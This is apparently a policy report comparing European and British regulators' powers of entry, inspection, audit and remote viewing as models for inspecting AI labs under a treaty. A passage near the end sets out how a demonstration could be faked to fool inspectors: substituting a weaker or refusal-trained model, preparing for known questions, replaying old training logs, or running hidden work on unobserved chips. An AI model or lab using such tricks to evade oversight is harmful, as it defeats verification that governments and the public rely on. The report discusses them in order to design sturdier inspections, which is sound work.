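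The Irish warrant also suits a treaty in two smaller ways. It allows entry "at any time or times" after the judge issues it, so officers can return. The officer may also bring "such other person" as they consider necessary, with no stated requirement that this person be Irish or work for the regulator. A foreign chip specialist could presumably attend, though the powers to search and inspect would still belong to the Irish officer.

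Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads cross-border cases. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for much of the industry. However, it has little to inspect physically. A Dublin head office may hold contracts, policies and correspondence, but the researchers and training clusters are in the United States.

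It is harder to tell how often officers enter premises in Ireland than in France. The key figures at the front of the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) cover complaints, decisions and fines, but not site visits. At the end of 2025 the regulator had 87 statutory inquiries open, 53 of them cross-border. It issued ten final decisions that year and imposed about €531 million in fines, nearly all of it on TikTok.

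The Irish regulator's inquiry into TikTok was conducted on paper and missed an inaccurate statement. TikTok said throughout the inquiry that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025, shortly before the decision, it told the regulator that it had discovered in February that some data had been stored there. The regulator then opened another inquiry. Irish officers could not have checked TikTok's original statement by entering its Dublin office, and they have no power to enter a building in China.

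### Visiting officials under Article 62

Article 62 of the GDPR provides for joint operations, in which staff of one EU member state's data protection authority take part in an investigation in another member state. If a company has establishments in several member states, or its activities are likely to substantially affect many people in them, the authority of each of those states has a right to take part.

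Visitors have a right to take part, but they may investigate only if the host authority allows it. The host authority can give them investigative powers under its own country's law or, if that law permits, let them use the powers they have at home. In both cases, they may act only under the guidance and in the presence of the host's staff. The host state is liable for any damage the visitors do, and can recover the money from the state that sent them.

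An AI treaty could use nearly all of this, since it covers who directs the foreign inspectors, whose law they follow and who pays for any damage they cause. According to the CNIL's charter, French law makes refusing to give relevant documents to officials visiting under Article 62 the same crime as refusing to give them to the CNIL's own staff. A country that wanted treaty inspectors to receive truthful answers could extend its obstruction offense to them in the same way.

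Authorities do not appear to carry out many joint operations under Article 62. The European Commission observed in its first evaluation of the GDPR, in June 2020, that they had not yet made full use of them. The CNIL's report for 2025 mentions joint inspections but does not give a number. Its one example is the CNIL's work with the Dutch authority on Uber, which the Dutch lead with French support. By contrast, the Irish regulator received 1,015 requests in 2025 under Article 61, which lets one authority ask another to provide information or carry out an inspection.

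Part of the reason is money. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff of all 27 national authorities for its report *GDPR in practice* (2024). Interviewees reported that complaints took up so much time that some authorities could not start investigations of their own. They also said authorities had trouble recruiting technical experts, whom private companies can pay more. A treaty that relied on joint inspections would need to fund them separately, or national authorities would put their own caseloads first.

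The EU's arrangement also depends on conditions that a treaty between rivals would lack. French and Dutch officials enforce the same regulation, owe similar duties of secrecy and answer ultimately to the same court. Even so, their governments kept visiting officials under the host authority's supervision.

### What the authorities have done with AI companies

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has relied mainly on conversation with AI companies. They bring products to the regulator before launch, and its staff recommend changes. The commission calls this "a voluntary, engagement-driven model" in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026), which covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. It keeps this work separate from formal inquiries.

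The work has grown quickly. Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* reports that a deputy commissioner said in May 2026 that the regulator had engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services over those five years. AI made up a quarter of all its engagement with companies and other controllers, and most of that concerned generative AI. *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, counts 1,222 supervision engagements on all subjects in 2025, 498 of them with multinational technology companies.

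This approach has an advantage over inspection because it can change a product before anyone uses it. But the regulator learns only what the company chooses to disclose. A treaty inspectorate needs to detect undisclosed training runs, and meetings are poorly suited to that.

The regulator has also used compulsion against AI companies, though mostly through legal proceedings. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok model on European users' public posts. X agreed within days to suspend the practice and later made the commitment permanent. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of personal data to train AI. Finextra's *Google PaLM 2 AI model under scrutiny by Irish watchdog* describes an earlier inquiry into whether Google met its duty to assess the risks to individuals before it used their data to develop a model. Investigators can answer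 that kind of question largely from documents.

Italy's authority has been more confrontational. It took enforcement action over ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika, and in early 2025 it banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot after the company replied that the GDPR did not apply to it. Andrews reports in *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances* that several other European authorities were monitoring DeepSeek or warning the public about it. An adviser at the Lithuanian authority told her that tracking every new AI product was not feasible. DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU, so the authorities had no local contact.

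In a project called PANAME, the CNIL and three other French public bodies are developing software to check whether an AI model processes personal data, according to the CNIL's *Annual report* (2026). Inspectors could use this software, and a treaty inspectorate would need a similar tool to answer its own questions, such as how much computation went into a model.

### Their roles under the AI Act

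The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives some data protection authorities a second role. Each member state names market surveillance authorities, which check that AI systems comply with the Act and can make unannounced visits under EU product law. States can mostly choose which bodies to name. But Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, told members of the European Parliament that for some high-risk systems, in areas such as border management and justice, states must name the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. Wiewiórowski heads the European Data Protection Supervisor, which is the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions.

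National choices differ:

- France has put the CNIL in charge of monitoring prohibited uses of AI. The CNIL expects to add certain high-risk systems soon, for example in employment, education and law enforcement.
- Ireland has given its regulator some functions, but the Data Protection Commission's *What is the DPC’s role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?* explains that its supervision and enforcement powers await further legislation.
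- Denmark made its data protection authority one of three market surveillance authorities.
- Italy chose its digital and cybersecurity agencies as its main AI authorities, despite the data protection authority's record with chatbots.

The AI Office, a part of the European Commission with its own inspection rules, has the main responsibility for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, rather than the data protection authorities. Mazur, in *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime*, points out that the AI Act has no provision to ensure that the AI Office and the data protection authorities tell each other when they open a case on the same model. A country that named a national authority for a treaty would need to close that gap, or two sets of officials could arrive at the same lab with conflicting demands.

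### When officials need a judge

However a country divides these jobs, its officials must respect Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, the home and correspondence. The Convention binds 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member state. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints under it, including those from companies.

In *Société Colas Est v France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights decided that the word "home" can cover a company's offices. In November 1985 French competition officials had raided 56 road-building and public works companies on the same day and taken several thousand documents. The law at the time did not require a judge's approval and let officials decide the number, length and scope of inspections. The Court accepted that a state may interfere more with business premises than with a private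 house, but found that the French rules offered too little protection against abuse.

The ruling left open whether other safeguards could replace a warrant, a question addressed in *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014). Czech competition officials had inspected a bakery company without a court order, on suspicion of price-fixing, and the authority fined the company for refusing to let them examine some of its correspondence. Czech courts reviewed the fine and later the price-fixing decision, but no court considered whether the inspection had been necessary, or whether it had lasted too long or covered too much. The Strasbourg judges held by four votes to three that this violated Article 8. Effective later review could have made up for the missing warrant, but only if it had covered the inspection itself.

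The EU Court of Justice took the same approach to the European Commission's competition inspections in *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015). The Commission can order these inspections without a judge's prior approval because EU judges can afterward review the order in full, on both the facts and the law. But the Court annulled the second and third of the three inspection orders against Deutsche Bahn. Before the first inspection, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion that the order did not cover, and they found documents about it that led to the two later orders. Orders for AI inspections could be annulled for the same reason if they relied on evidence of export violations found by inspectors who came to count chips but whose governments had briefed them to watch for such violations.

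This case law would allow a European country to admit treaty inspectors without a warrant, if the site's owner could afterward challenge the visit itself in court, whatever the inspectors found. The court would also have to be able to order the return or destruction of anything the inspectors should not have copied. A law that let companies contest only the penalty would repeat the Czech mistake, because most treaty inspections would presumably find nothing and so lead to no fine or decision to appeal.

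Court review after an inspection protects AI labs less well, because ordering officials to delete their copy of a model's weights doesn't help if a foreign government has already obtained them. If inspectors will copy weights, a judge's approval in advance would protect the company better, even where the Convention does not require it.

### How much freedom officials may have

The most recent major ruling on routine inspections is *Italgomme Pneumatici v Italy* (February 2025). Italian tax officials had entered the premises of several businesses and copied or taken accounts, invoices and other records. The officials' own superiors had authorized the visits and did not have to justify them. A tax court could review the visits only if a tax assessment followed, and then only to a limited extent.

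The Strasbourg Court found unanimously that Italian law gave the officials unfettered discretion. It accepted that tax authorities need to inspect businesses, and it did not require them to suspect wrongdoing before every visit. But it expected Italy to change its law to state when and on what conditions officials may enter, require them to give reasons that fit those conditions, and allow a court to review the visit effectively. It also expected safeguards against indiscriminate access to records, or at least against keeping and using records unrelated to the inspection. Later that year Italy changed its law to require tax officials to explain in writing why they are making each visit.

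Routine inspections under an AI treaty could meet this standard fairly easily. A statute could require inspectors to visit declared sites chosen by random draw, and the authorization could give the date and result of the draw as its reason. A statute that let the national authority inspect any data center "where appropriate" would be riskier, because it would leave the choice to officials, as the French law of 1985 and the Italian law did.

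EU competition law would be a poor model for routine visits because its inspections require suspicion. In July 2025 the EU's General Court partly annulled an order to inspect the tire maker Michelin because the European Commission lacked sufficiently serious evidence for one of the periods it was investigating.

### Copying servers and mailboxes

Inspectors often cannot tell on the spot which files they need. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013), tax auditors asked for a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared. The companies objected that the server held private emails and the data of businesses the auditors were not examining. They eventually handed over a backup tape in a sealed envelope while they contested the demand.

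The Strasbourg Court found no violation, by five votes to two, although no judge had approved the demand beforehand. Because the companies had mixed their files together, the auditors did not have to rely on the companies to pick out the relevant ones. Several safeguards also supported the tax office's case: the company under audit had received notice long in advance, the tape stayed sealed during the complaint, the companies could attend when the auditors opened it, and the office had to destroy its copy after the audit. AI labs that rent computing power similarly share machines with other customers. A lab could probably not defeat an inspection by arguing that the machines also hold other customers' data, but the inspectors would need similar procedures to protect those customers.

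In *Nexans v Commission* (2020), the EU Court of Justice let competition inspectors copy hard drives and continue the search at the Commission's offices in Brussels, with the company's lawyers present. The same procedure would be useful to treaty inspectors who have to review long logs of computing jobs. But the case concerned business records, and the company did not stand to lose anything comparable to the weights of a leading AI model.

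Even when officials have a warrant, seizing or copying mailboxes can violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights if the courts do not properly examine the company's complaint. French competition officials had a warrant when they seized entire mailboxes, including messages from lawyers, from two construction companies. In *Vinci Construction v France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the judge who heard the companies' complaint had not examined whether the officials should return particular messages. In *UAB Kesko Senukai Lithuania v Lithuania* (2023), competition officials also had a court's permission to inspect, but the Court found a violation because the national courts declined to examine the company's complaint about the copying of its employees' mailboxes.

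In the Portuguese case *IMI*, the competition authority had seized employees' business emails with a prosecutor's permission, which raised the question of whether EU law requires a judge's approval first. Advocate General Laila Medina advised the EU Court of Justice in June 2024 that it does not if there are strict safeguards and full later review, though countries may still require it themselves. Her opinion does not bind the Court. In October 2024, in a case about a suspect's mobile phone, the Court held that police generally need approval from a court or independent body before they try to read the data on a phone. A work mailbox usually reveals less about a person than a phone does, but people use both for private messages, so inspectors who want researchers' emails would be safer with a judge's order.

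### What a judge may ask of an outside body

When an international body demands an inspection, a national judge may have to approve the use of force without knowing much about the case. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in *Roquette Frères* (2002). The European Commission suspected a French starch producer of taking part in a cartel and ordered an inspection. French officials asked a judge in Lille to authorize entry in case the company resisted. The judge agreed, and the company later complained that he had seen no evidence against it.

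The Court held that a national judge must check that the Commission's order is authentic and that the proposed use of force is neither arbitrary nor disproportionate. The judge may not decide whether the inspection is needed, and may not demand the Commission's file. The Commission must describe the suspected violation, explain what it is looking for and substantiate its claim to hold evidence that gives reasonable grounds for suspicion. If the explanation is inadequate, the judge can ask for more details and can refuse to authorize force if the Commission does not provide them.

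A treaty law could divide the work the same way for challenge inspections. The inspectorate would give the judge a reasoned account of its suspicion without naming the spy or satellite behind it, and the judge could rule within hours because there would be no file to read. But the Lille judge could leave the evidence to the Commission because EU courts could examine the order afterward and annul it. A company could not sue the draft AI treaty's Executive Council in any comparable court. A European judge would therefore have good reason to ask the inspectorate for more than the Commission had to provide, unless the treaty set up an independent tribunal that could see the secret evidence.

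## Ofcom's power to watch an online platform's algorithms at work

Once a judge lets inspectors into a building, they still have to find out what the computers inside are doing. The GDPR gives officials access to data processing equipment but doesn't specify whether a company must show them how the equipment works. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 explicitly lets Ofcom, which also supervises telecoms network security, order a company to run its algorithms while officials watch.

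The Act obliges online companies to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. It applies to "regulated services", which are mainly services where users share content with each other, search engines and pornography sites. Many of these services use algorithms to decide what each user sees, and a written policy is poor evidence of how they behave. Ofcom's officials can watch the algorithms running, either at the company's premises under Schedule 12 to the Act, *OFCOM’s powers of entry, inspection and audit*, or from their own offices under section 100.

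### Entry on seven days' notice

Ofcom can send officials without a warrant into premises that it believes a company uses to provide a regulated service, even if it does not suspect a breach. It must give the occupier seven days' notice. The officials must come at a reasonable hour and do only what Ofcom's work under the Act requires.

Once inside, officials may inspect any document or equipment they find, copy documents and watch the service operate. They can also require anyone on the premises to answer relevant questions. They have more freedom to look around than ICO staff do under an assessment notice, which lets the company direct staff to particular equipment.

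Ofcom can require a test or demonstration during the visit by giving notice at least seven days ahead. Officials then watch the results in real time on equipment at the site.

Seven days is enough time to delete a log or replace one model with another. One respondent to Ofcom's consultation on these powers worried that companies would use the time to hide or destroy evidence. Ofcom replied that only Parliament could shorten the period, and that destroying evidence demanded in a notice is a crime. But this offense covers only the information and documents that the notice asks for, so a company could apparently delete a file that Ofcom did not know to mention.

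### Audits on 28 days' notice

An audit notice needs 28 days. Ofcom can use an audit to check whether a company complies with the Act, or to assess how likely it is to break the rules and what would reduce the risk. As well as admitting officials to its premises, the company may have to:

- direct them to documents of a specified kind
- show them, in real time, how specified systems or algorithms operate
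- perform a specified test while they watch
- explain what they see and give them copies in whatever form they request
- make staff available for interview, if the staff are willing
- pay some or all of the reasonable costs

The power in the audit notice most useful for AI inspections is the right to watch the algorithm at work. A test shows how a system responds to chosen inputs, while a demonstration of its normal operation can also reveal the steps between input and output. But the audit notice has the same weakness as the ICO's assessment notice, because officials rely on the company to point out the documents they see.

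The 28 days would suit a first visit to a large declared site, when inspectors and the operator have to agree on test procedures. But an audit would be useless for investigating a suspected training run, which could be over before the 28 days had passed.

Once Ofcom has opened an investigation, section 106 of the Act lets it require a company's current and former employees to attend an interview, even if they live abroad. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime. Like the ICO's interview power, this would not cover routine conversations with researchers at a lab that nobody suspects.

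### What a magistrate's warrant adds

To obtain a warrant, Ofcom must give a magistrate sworn evidence that a company uses the premises to provide a regulated service. The magistrate must also find reasonable grounds to suspect that the company has broken a duty under the Act, and that relevant information, documents or equipment are on the premises. In addition, at least one of six conditions must hold:

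- Ofcom gave notice of a visit, but the occupier refused entry.
- Someone disobeyed an order that officials gave during a visit without a warrant.
- The occupier did not provide the information, documents or test that Ofcom had demanded for the visit.
- The company disobeyed an audit notice.
- Giving notice would defeat the purpose of entry.
- Ofcom needs access urgently.

Ofcom therefore cannot get a warrant just because a company refuses a routine visit. It must also have grounds to suspect another breach, even though intentionally obstructing its officials is a crime. Under the ICO's Schedule 15 powers, by contrast, a judge can issue a warrant solely because a company disobeyed an assessment notice. A law on routine treaty inspections would need to copy the ICO's version.

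With a warrant, officials may use reasonable force, search the premises, open containers and film what they find. They can seize documents and any equipment, and keep them for as long as necessary. They can also demand electronic information accessible from the premises, even if the company stores it elsewhere.

Schedule 12 lets officials operate equipment only to turn stored information into a readable form that they can take away. It would be hard to argue that this covers entering new questions into a language model, whose answers do not exist until it generates them. The list of warrant powers doesn't mention tests or demonstrations. Officials can demand any help they reasonably require, which might include a demonstration, but a company could dispute that.

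As a result, Ofcom can arrive without warning or order a demonstration, but it has no clear right to do both at once. Treaty inspectors would often want both, because a lab that knows the date of a test can prepare for it.

The rules on outside experts are a better model. Officials with a warrant may bring anyone they consider necessary. These people can exercise all the powers of the warrant, including search and seizure, as long as an authorized official accompanies and supervises them. The schedule does not require them to be British. International inspectors could work in the same way, with a national official accompanying them throughout.

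Ofcom might even be able to authorize outsiders directly, since the schedule lets it authorize "persons" in writing and doesn't require them to be its staff. When Google asked whether the people who enter would be Ofcom employees, Ofcom said only that all of them would have to follow its rules on confidentiality and information security.

Several limits would matter to a treaty:

- The powers cover premises in the UK only, and never homes.
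- Officials cannot demand or inspect legally privileged material on any subject. The ICO's rules protect only legal advice about data protection.
- A warrant allows one entry unless it specifies more, and all entries must take place within a month of its issue. That rules out permanent monitoring.

### Penalties

Anyone who intentionally obstructs an inspection, audit or search faces up to two years in prison, a fine or both. The same maximum applies to people who disobey officials during a visit without a reasonable excuse, or who knowingly or recklessly give them materially false information.

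Ofcom can also impose its own fines for disobeying officials during a visit or ignoring an information notice. The maximum is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Fines for withholding information can be much smaller. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering an information request. A £30,000 fine would be trivial for a leading AI lab, so a treaty law would need fines large enough to outweigh the value of what a lab might hide.

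### Watching from a distance

Many online companies have no premises in Britain, so Ofcom cannot use Schedule 12 against them. Section 100 partly makes up for this by letting Ofcom send an information notice to anyone who appears to have information it needs. Ofcom can use the notice to demand documents held abroad, and to require the recipient to create new information, for example by running test data through an algorithm and reporting the results.

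Ofcom can require a company, with seven days' notice, to let officials watch remotely as a system operates or a test runs. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) calls this demand a Remote Viewing Information Notice. Ofcom can send one to providers of regulated services and to some companies that support them, such as app stores. It expects sharing a screen on a video call to be enough in most cases.

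The company's employees run the test. Ofcom cannot control the service, change it or require anyone to weaken its encryption. But it can set the terms of the test and supply the test data, which it may protect with a password. It plans to use the company's test servers where possible and to collect summarized results, such as averages. It does not expect to order open-ended or continuous tests. These choices protect users' privacy and avoid slowing down the service, but they also mean that Ofcom is not watching the system the public uses.

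The Children's Commissioner's Office, which represents children's interests in England, criticized remote viewing during the consultation. It expected the information to be "two-dimensional and time-limited", and wanted an independent viewer from a government agency to watch alongside Ofcom. Ofcom replied that knowingly or recklessly giving false information is already a crime, and that requiring another viewer was outside the scope of the Act. But the threat of prosecution only deters a company that thinks it might be caught, and deception is difficult to detect over a shared screen.

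OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, suggested a method called remote execution, which generally means that an outsider's code runs on the company's systems and only the results leave them. Ofcom replied that it still thought screen sharing would generally be enough. Remote execution would suit AI inspections better, because inspectors could write their own tests without taking away any model weights or user data. They would still need to check that their code ran on the right system.

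The table compares the four ways in which Ofcom can see a company's systems.

| | Entry without a warrant | Audit | Warrant | Remote viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 7 days | 28 days | None | 7 days |
| Suspicion of a breach needed? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Clear right to a live test? | Yes, if a notice demands it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reasonable force? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can the system be outside the UK? | Only if officials can view it from UK premises | Only if officials can view it from UK premises | Only if officials can open its stored data from UK premises | Yes |

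Ofcom can also order a test without watching it. Ofcom points out that the Act sets no minimum notice for such a test, but says it would set a proportionate deadline. Ofcom then relies entirely on the results the company sends.

### When Ofcom would use each power

Ofcom says it will choose the least burdensome power that achieves its purpose. It expects to use remote viewing mainly in serious or complex cases, and less often than ordinary information notices. It sets a high threshold for entry and audits, and is likely to enter premises only when its other powers would probably not produce the information it needs. Even if a company has a British office, Ofcom may prefer a video call to a visit.

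OpenMined and UK Finance, a trade body for banks, wanted Ofcom to audit more often. OpenMined objected to waiting until a system had caused significant harm. Ofcom kept its high threshold because it considers entering premises a serious step, even as part of an audit.

An AI treaty would reverse this order, since inspectors would visit declared sites routinely. Schedule 12 would allow that, because entry on seven days' notice requires no suspicion, but it gives Ofcom little direction on how to choose which company to visit. A company could cite *Italgomme*, in which the Strasbourg court criticized Italian law for leaving such choices to officials. Ofcom's guidance narrows the choice, but it is not binding.

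A company might find it hard to challenge its selection. The law firm Bristows writes in *Nowhere to hide?* that companies need the Upper Tribunal's permission to appeal against Ofcom's decisions. The tribunal then applies the principles of judicial review, which makes an appeal hard to win.

### What Ofcom has used so far

There is no public record of Ofcom entering premises, carrying out a Schedule 12 audit or watching a demonstration remotely. In October 2026 Bristows wrote that some of Ofcom's "more intrusive powers are yet to be tested", but did not list them. Ofcom may have watched a demonstration remotely without announcing it, because the law generally forbids it to reveal who has received a notice.

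Ofcom often uses ordinary information notices. It had issued 232 notices under section 100 by 18 November 2025, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2025), which does not count remote viewing separately. By 10 December 2025, the date of that reply, Ofcom had found three companies in breach of their duty to answer: 4chan, AVS Group and Itai Tech. A later reply, Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), counts 197 notices sent to businesses with US addresses by 26 February 2026. Ofcom sent none of these through the treaty under which Britain and the United States help each other with criminal cases. It can evidently question American companies without their government's help, but it could not send officials to an American data center in the same way.

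Ofcom's most important AI case so far concerns Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After reports that people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. According to Ofcom (2026), it sent the first binding information requests the following week.

In February and March, Ofcom's researchers also tested X and Grok from outside, using the regulator's own accounts and devices, as described in Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, updated since). This approach needs no power of entry, and the company does not control what they type. But the researchers see only what the company offers to users.

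On 14 October 2026 the case was still open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that Ofcom had used its formal powers to gather extensive information, but doesn't specify which powers. Ofcom had found that, under certain conditions, accounts with no proof of age could still reach pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content.

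Ofcom did not extend the investigation to xAI, the provider of the separate Grok app. Ofcom explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. It therefore could not investigate whether the Grok app was creating illegal images. Ofcom continued to question xAI and was considering an investigation into xAI's age checks for pornography.

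Since then Ofcom has tested more AI products from outside. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) of June announced research on chatbots including ChatGPT, Grok, SnapMyAI and Talkie, using accounts for fictional teenagers and adults. For separate research on online platforms, Ofcom plans, where necessary, to use accounts that nobody can trace to it. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) of August calls its outside tests of Instagram, Facebook, X and Telegram a "behavioural audit", but these are not audits under Schedule 12.

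In May 2026 TikTok and YouTube refused to make significant changes to the systems that choose what children see, according to *TikTok, YouTube face extra scrutiny from UK's Ofcom over child safeguards brushoff* (Figueiredo, 2026). Ofcom responded with closer supervision and further questions about the companies' answers, although the dispute seemed a natural occasion for a live demonstration of the algorithms. Because of Ofcom's caution, nobody outside the regulator and the companies can yet judge how well its demonstration powers work.

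### If the system were a language model or a training run

Ofcom could already demand a demonstration of a chatbot that searches the web, if it needed one to enforce the Act. Its powers would be harder to apply to a training run, because a model in training has no users yet. A treaty law could adapt the clause on tests and demonstrations to cover both.

For a language model, it might read:

> The operator must help an inspector use a screen at the declared site to watch a named model answer questions that the inspector supplies.

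For a training run:

> The operator must help an inspector watch a named training run on a screen at the declared site for a stated period. The display must include the number of chips in use and the total operations so far.

Suppose inspectors bring 500 questions to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon. An engineer enters them, and the model gives no dangerous answers. The inspectors now know how some system behaved that day, but they can't be sure it was the model they came to test. The engineer could have connected the screen to a weaker model, or to a copy trained to refuse such questions. If the company had seen the questions in advance, it could also have prepared for them.

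Inspectors could compare the answers with those from ordinary user accounts, as Ofcom could with Grok, but only if the company had released the model. For an unreleased model, they could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file and compare it with one the lab had registered earlier. They would then have to confirm that the machine answering their questions was running that file, which they could not do by watching a screen.

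An honest demonstration can also miss rare behavior. If a model gives dangerous help in response to one question in 1,000, a random set of 500 questions has about a 60 percent chance of missing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰). And the company does not have to show a stronger model that the inspectors don't know about.

The training run has similar problems. Say a site has 10,000 H100 chips and the screen shows a permitted run on 9,000 of them. The figures come from the company's own software, which could be replaying an earlier run. Even if they are accurate, an inspector can't tell from them what the other 1,000 chips are doing. By the calculation behind the draft treaty's size threshold, those chips could reach 10²² operations in a few hours, and a run of that size needs approval.

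Inspectors would learn much more if they could choose the machines on the day, enter the questions themselves, attach their own power meters, and take a checkpoint to rerun part of the training elsewhere. A right to view covers none of this, so a treaty law would have to add rights to operate, test and install equipment.

Requiring a demonstration alongside these checks would still be worthwhile, because a company would probably need several engineers to fake one, and inspectors could later interview them separately.

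## Telecoms regulators: testing and entering network sites

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom's officials mostly watch while a company's engineers run the tests. Ofcom has broader powers over phone and broadband networks, where it can order technical tests, including simulated attacks by an outside firm. These networks run from halls of racks, cables and cooling equipment, which are the closest match to an AI data center among the sites a communications regulator inspects.

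### What Ofcom can order a network company to do

The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* added sections 105N to 105R to Britain's Communications Act 2003. These sections came into force in October 2022 and apply to companies that provide public telecoms networks or services. These companies must protect their networks against hacking, outages and other failures. Even if it does not suspect a breach, Ofcom can use section 105N to assess whether a company is doing so, or arrange for someone else to.

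To carry out an assessment, Ofcom can serve an assessment notice under section 105O. The notice can require the company to:

- carry out specified tests of the network, or arrange for another person to do so
- make staff available for interview, if the staff are willing
- let officials enter specified premises and observe any operation there that relates to the network
- direct them to equipment and documents of a specified description, and let them examine these
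- explain what they see and give them copies

Much of this matches the ICO's assessment notice, but the power to order tests is new. Both powers share the weakness that the company directs officials to the equipment. Ofcom specifies the test, which can cover the company's buildings and staff as well as its machines. For example, testers could send employees fake emails or try to talk their way past reception.

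This would help treaty inspectors with one of the less intrusive checks that Scher and Thiergart suggest, confirming that the cabling between groups of chips is too slow for large-scale training. A notice like Ofcom's could require the operator to send data between two groups that the inspectors choose while outside engineers measure the speed. The inspectors would not need to see any code or weights.

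Section 105O allows a test that risks damage or a security breach only if it uses techniques that an attacker might use. That probably rules out the destructive testing of sample chips that Brundage and colleagues include in their most demanding audits. Simulated attacks would be a problem under a treaty because the testers learn how to break in, and no government would want a rival's officials to learn that about its leading labs. An independent company could run the attack and tell the inspectorate only whether the site passed.

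Ofcom employees, or anyone else Ofcom authorizes, can enter. *Power of OFCOM to give assessment notices*, the text of section 105O, sets no nationality requirement, so Ofcom could authorize a foreign inspector to take part. Officials may not enter homes or demand legally privileged material.

The company must pay the costs that Ofcom reasonably incurs in the assessment. A large phone company can afford this, but a university department with a small cluster could struggle to pay for several days of outside engineers' work. Legislators could base the charge on the size of the cluster or have the state pay.

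### Appeals and the urgent notice

An ordinary assessment notice cannot take effect until the time for an appeal has run out, and an appeal suspends it. Ofcom can shorten this wait by stating in the notice why the company must comply urgently, but it must still allow at least 14 days. In 14 days, the smallest cluster that the draft treaty would require states to declare could complete about two training runs of the size that needs approval.

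Even after an urgent notice, a company that appeals within the 14 days can keep officials out until the appeal ends. Orders to run tests or make staff available for interview remain in force, so in principle an outside testing firm could be working in the building while Ofcom's officials wait for the tribunal. The company can also ask the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, to cancel the notice's urgent status or change the deadline, and that court's decision is final.

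Sections 105N to 105R do not let officials use force or apply for a warrant. If a company refuses to cooperate, Ofcom can fine it or take other enforcement action. That may be enough to make a phone company cooperate if it expects to deal with Ofcom for decades, but it would be much less effective against a lab that would rather pay a fine than show inspectors a banned training run.

### From questionnaires to site visits

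In its 2022 *General statement of policy under section 105Y of the Communications Act 2003*, Ofcom said it would rely mainly on written information requests and did not plan to use assessment notices routinely in the early years. Issuing one would probably mean that its concerns had grown.

By September 2025 Ofcom was supervising 38 large and medium-sized companies in this way. It had completed two rounds of requests, covering 67 of the 258 measures in the government's code of practice, and had sent a third covering 64 more. Companies had six months to answer each round. The published version of its security report for that year, Ofcom (2026), does not mention any assessment notice, but it leaves out some passages.

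The report also shows the limits of written answers. One company's replies were so poor that Ofcom sent it a warning letter. Companies reported only nine cyber incidents in the year, four of which were probably too minor to require a report, and Ofcom was checking whether such a low number could be right. Meanwhile, Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, was spying on networks in about 80 countries. A questionnaire cannot reveal an intrusion that the company has missed. Ofcom announced that it would make more use of its inspection and targeted testing powers the following year.

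In May 2026 Ofcom proposed changing its policy to match. Under its *Draft revised General statement of policy under section 105Y*, an assessment notice would no longer necessarily mean that Ofcom's concerns had grown, and could sometimes be more proportionate than another written request. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, a law firm newsletter, describes this as making the notices part of Ofcom's ordinary supervision. The consultation, *Proposals to update our General Statement of Policy under section 105Y* (2026), closed on 4 August.

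The proposal is modest evidence that regulators who start with paperwork later want site visits. Ofcom would still send companies a draft notice for comment when it thought this appropriate, which would be unwise if the company might have something to hide.

Ofcom must state in each annual report how many times officials entered premises under these notices. A treaty law could copy this rule so that other governments could see whether a national authority was inspecting at all.

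### Tests that stop short of the secret

Ofcom also runs a voluntary testing program called TBEST, which began in 2018. An independent company attacks a telecoms provider as a well-resourced hacker would, usually in four ways: from the internet, with an insider's access, through a supplier and, where relevant, by physical intrusion. The provider, Ofcom and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre agree beforehand on "flags", points that an attacker could reach only by defeating the important defenses. For example, testers who gain control of the system that manages access to the core network have shown that those defenses can be defeated, so they do not need to enter the core itself.

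The same method could show whether a thief could steal a lab's model weights, and no one would have to open the file to find out. Providers that take part regularly are less likely to face a compulsory test, which gives them a reason to volunteer.

### Search warrants for radio equipment

Ofcom's powers over radio equipment are older and in some ways stronger. It manages the radio spectrum in Britain, and using a transmitter without a required license is a crime. Section 97 of the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, *Powers of entry and search*, lets a magistrate issue a warrant based on sworn evidence. The magistrate must have reasonable grounds to suspect an offense under the Act (with a few exceptions) and to suspect that evidence of it is on the premises or in the vehicle, ship or aircraft named in the application.

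With a warrant, people authorized by Ofcom can enter by reasonable force, search the premises, and examine and test any equipment they find. Anyone on the premises must give them any help they reasonably require with the testing. The warrant lasts three months in England and Wales and one month in Scotland and Northern Ireland, compared with seven days for an ICO warrant.

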